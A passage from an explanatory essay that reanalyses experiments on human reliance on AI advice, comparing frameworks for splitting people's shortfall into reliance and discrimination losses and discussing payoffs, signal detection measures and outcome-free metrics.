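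For the lower bound, they use a clustering algorithm to group similar cases and find the better answer for each group. More groups bring the estimate closer to the benchmark but also fit more noise, so they choose the number of groups by checking the results on cases they left out. If the algorithm could only separate cases 1–5 from cases 6–10, the ideal decision-maker would adopt the AI's answer in the first group and score 7.3 points. Ruth also scores 7.3, so she would appear to have lost nothing.

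Guo and colleagues use the upper bound for their main results, even though it reintroduces the hindsight they object to. They repeated the analysis with the lower bound and report that their conclusions held in all three experiments. This makes the conclusions more credible, but not the exact estimates of the losses.

They measure uncertainty with a bootstrap that resamples single observations instead of whole participants, so the intervals may be too narrow. The intervals also don't include the gap between the two bounds.

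### Three experiments reanalysed

Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with varying help from an AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond AI advice* that the AI was 87% accurate and unaided people 51%. Guo and colleagues found that always following the AI beat the participants in almost every condition, and that the benchmark was only slightly higher than always following the AI. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and an AI can do better together. It also shows that dividing by V* − V₀ inflates the loss when that difference is small. If the benchmark were 90%, someone who scored 75% would have a total loss of (90 − 75)/(90 − 87), or 500%.

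Participants in that experiment did better when the researchers told them how accurate the AI was than when a heatmap highlighted the words behind its prediction. Reliance loss was similar in the two conditions, but discrimination loss was lower when people knew the AI's accuracy. This is surprising, since a single accuracy figure doesn't show which reviews the AI gets wrong.

In the most important reanalysis, Guo and colleagues used data from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), in which participants answered multiple-choice questions from the US law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues chose an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't improve their overall accuracy. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong,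 so Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance.

Guo and colleagues found that people adopted the AI's answers too often in every condition. But the best possible score at those adoption rates was very close to the benchmark, so reliance loss was small. Most of the large shortfall was discrimination loss, as with Sam. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people recognise when the AI is likely to be right, rather than raise or lower their overall trust in it.

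However, the procedure in their appendix could produce this result by itself. To find V(α), it ranks all of a participant's cases by the AI's expected advantage, including those where the first answer already matched the AI's. These cases have an advantage of zero, so they rank above those where the AI is probably wrong. The ideal decision-maker can therefore assign any surplus adoptions to them without any loss. If Ruth and Sam also had ten cases of agreement, the procedure would give them a reliance loss of 0% instead of 10%. Someone who followed the AI in all ten disagreements would also get 0%, although the correct figure is 100%.

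If the researchers' code follows the printed procedure, reliance loss for people who over-rely will be close to zero in almost any experiment with enough agreement. The total shortfall would still be correct, but it would be divided incorrectly between the two losses. Losses from under-reliance don't have this problem, because there are no surplus adoptions. Running the published code on disagreements alone would show whether the code has this problem.

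The last experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested, both as a probability and as a yes or no. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's prediction, while others saw it from the start. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss among those who answered first.

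They also conclude that people are better at giving probabilities than yes-or-no answers, partly because the probability scores were higher. But their scoring rule is 1 minus the squared error, so someone who says 50% every time scores 0.75. Someone giving yes-or-no answers would have to be right 75% of the time to match that. It is fairer to compare people's answers with and without the AI's help within each task. With that help, their probabilities improved but their yes-or-no answers did not.

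### Whose first answer?

The framework assumes that people form their own answer before they consult the AI, but some studies don't collect that answer from the people who receive the AI's prediction. Lai and Tan's unaided answers come from a separate control group, and Fogliato and colleagues' participants who saw the prediction immediately gave no first answer. Guo and colleagues' formal model treats the human answer as a draw from the answers people give to the same case, so another person's answer can substitute for the missing one.

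Using a stand-in for a person's first answer can make people look reliant when they aren't. Suppose unaided people match the AI's answer on a random half of the hotel reviews. A participant who ignores the AI will match it in half of the cases where her stand-in did not, so her measured adoption rate will be 50% even though she never changed her mind. This also weakens the comparison between Fogliato and colleagues' two groups, since only one of them recorded real first answers.

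Another limitation is that the ideal decision-maker has to pick one of the two answers, so a person who combines them sensibly can score above the supposed maximum. Suppose a defendant's true risk of rearrest is 40%, the human predicts 20% and the AI predicts 60%. Under the squared-error rule, either prediction has an expected score of 0.72, while predicting 40% has an expected score of 0.76. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the framework may not suit continuous answers, and Ferrario and colleagues treat the possibility of a new, combined answer as a main reason to look beyond reliance.

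### Who decides what a mistake costs?

The appropriate adoption rate depends on the payoff. Suppose that in all ten cases the AI recommends release and the person prefers detention. If a wrong release is three times as bad as a needless detention, adopting the AI's answer is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Only cases 1 to 3 meet that threshold, so the appropriate rate falls from 60% to 30%. The reliance loss of the person who adopted three answers falls from 40% to zero, while Ruth's rises from 10% to 200%.

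Participants need to know the payoff too. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can't call decisions flawed unless an ideal participant could have worked out the best response from the information provided. Otherwise, participants who guess different aims are in effect solving different problems. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that reported such flaws, only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

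Outside the laboratory, there may be no agreed payoff. Liu and colleagues cite research on housing vouchers in which the priority rules combined health needs, ties to the local community and ideas about who deserves help. An analyst who reduced these to one score would be making a policy choice, and the reliance losses would depend on it.

### Newer ways to divide the shortfall

Berger and colleagues separate how willing people are to take advice from how well they choose when to take it, without specifying an ideal decision-maker. They use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people tell a signal from noise, and treat correct advice as the signal. Discrimination is the difference between how readily a person adopts correct and incorrect advice, and response bias is a general tendency to accept or reject advice.

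They applied this to more than 41,000 judgements in ten datasets, including Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, Fogliato and colleagues' rearrest predictions and two sets of reviews from Bansal and colleagues' study. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. When they disagreed, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. The AI was right in about 62% of disagreements and the participants' choices were right in about 52%, so participants would have done better by always adopting the AI's answer.

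Berger and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling right advice from wrong and also take too little advice. Their comparison suggests that taking too little was the larger problem. When a second person judged the disputed cases without seeing the AI's answer, that person sided with the AI in 71% of cases where it was right and 53% where it was wrong. The usual measure of discrimination, which converts each pair of rates to positions on a normal curve and subtracts one from the other, is 0.43 for the people who received advice and 0.48 for the second person. The two were therefore almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the second person did better mainly by siding with the AI more often.

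People judging the hotel reviews could have improved a lot just by following the AI more. But on Bansal and colleagues' book reviews, people were 88% accurate, the AI was 84% accurate, and response bias was close to neutral, so a large improvement would have required better discrimination. This result fits the reanalysis of the law school questions, where the AI was also about as accurate as the participants, and it doesn't depend on the doubtful ranking procedure.

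Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, cover any kind of decision, not just choices between two answers. They define the effect of an AI as the value its information could add to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for using that information imperfectly. If a doctor is right 70% of the time alone, could reach 80% with ideal use of the AI, and actually reaches 68%, the added value is 10 points and the penalty is 12. In their model, the penalty arises because people treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own and count the shared part twice. The radiologists described earlier made the same mistake, according to the best-fitting model of their behavior.

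Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, relax the original framework's requirements for a first answer and an agreed payoff. They calculate how much an ideal decision-maker who knows a person's decisions would gain by also seeing the AI's predictions. This requires only the person's final decisions, and if there is no agreed payoff, the analysis can cover every scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. A large gain means that the predictions contain useful information the person hasn't used. A small gain is ambiguous because the predictions may be useless or the person may already be using them fully.

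Researchers also disagree about what would help people choose better when to rely on a prediction. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only if they let people verify the answer, as a line drawn through a maze lets them check the solution. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) rejects this, arguing that an explanation that doesn't reveal the answer may still be informative when combined with the prediction and the facts of the case.

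### The case for measures without a correct answer

All these methods require the true outcome, which courts never learn for the defendants they detain. Researchers can therefore check a tool's advice to release only when the judge followed it, but calculating discrimination loss also requires checking the advice that judges rejected. The admissions experiment had no correct answers to check against.

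Ferrario and colleagues add that measures of joint performance are available too late to guide the decision at hand. These measures also usually cover only accuracy, not fairness or the time and effort people spend checking the AI.

The adoption rate, the score effect and r − b avoid these problems because they describe decisions without judging how good they are. A court that discovers a fault in its risk tool needs to know which judges' decisions the scores affected most, and it can find out without agreeing on how bad a wrongful release is. These measures can't show that Ruth uses the AI better than Sam, since both adopt its answer in 70% of disagreements. But if the AI's answers became faulty without anyone noticing, and both kept adopting them at that rate, the fault would change as many of Ruth's decisions as Sam's.
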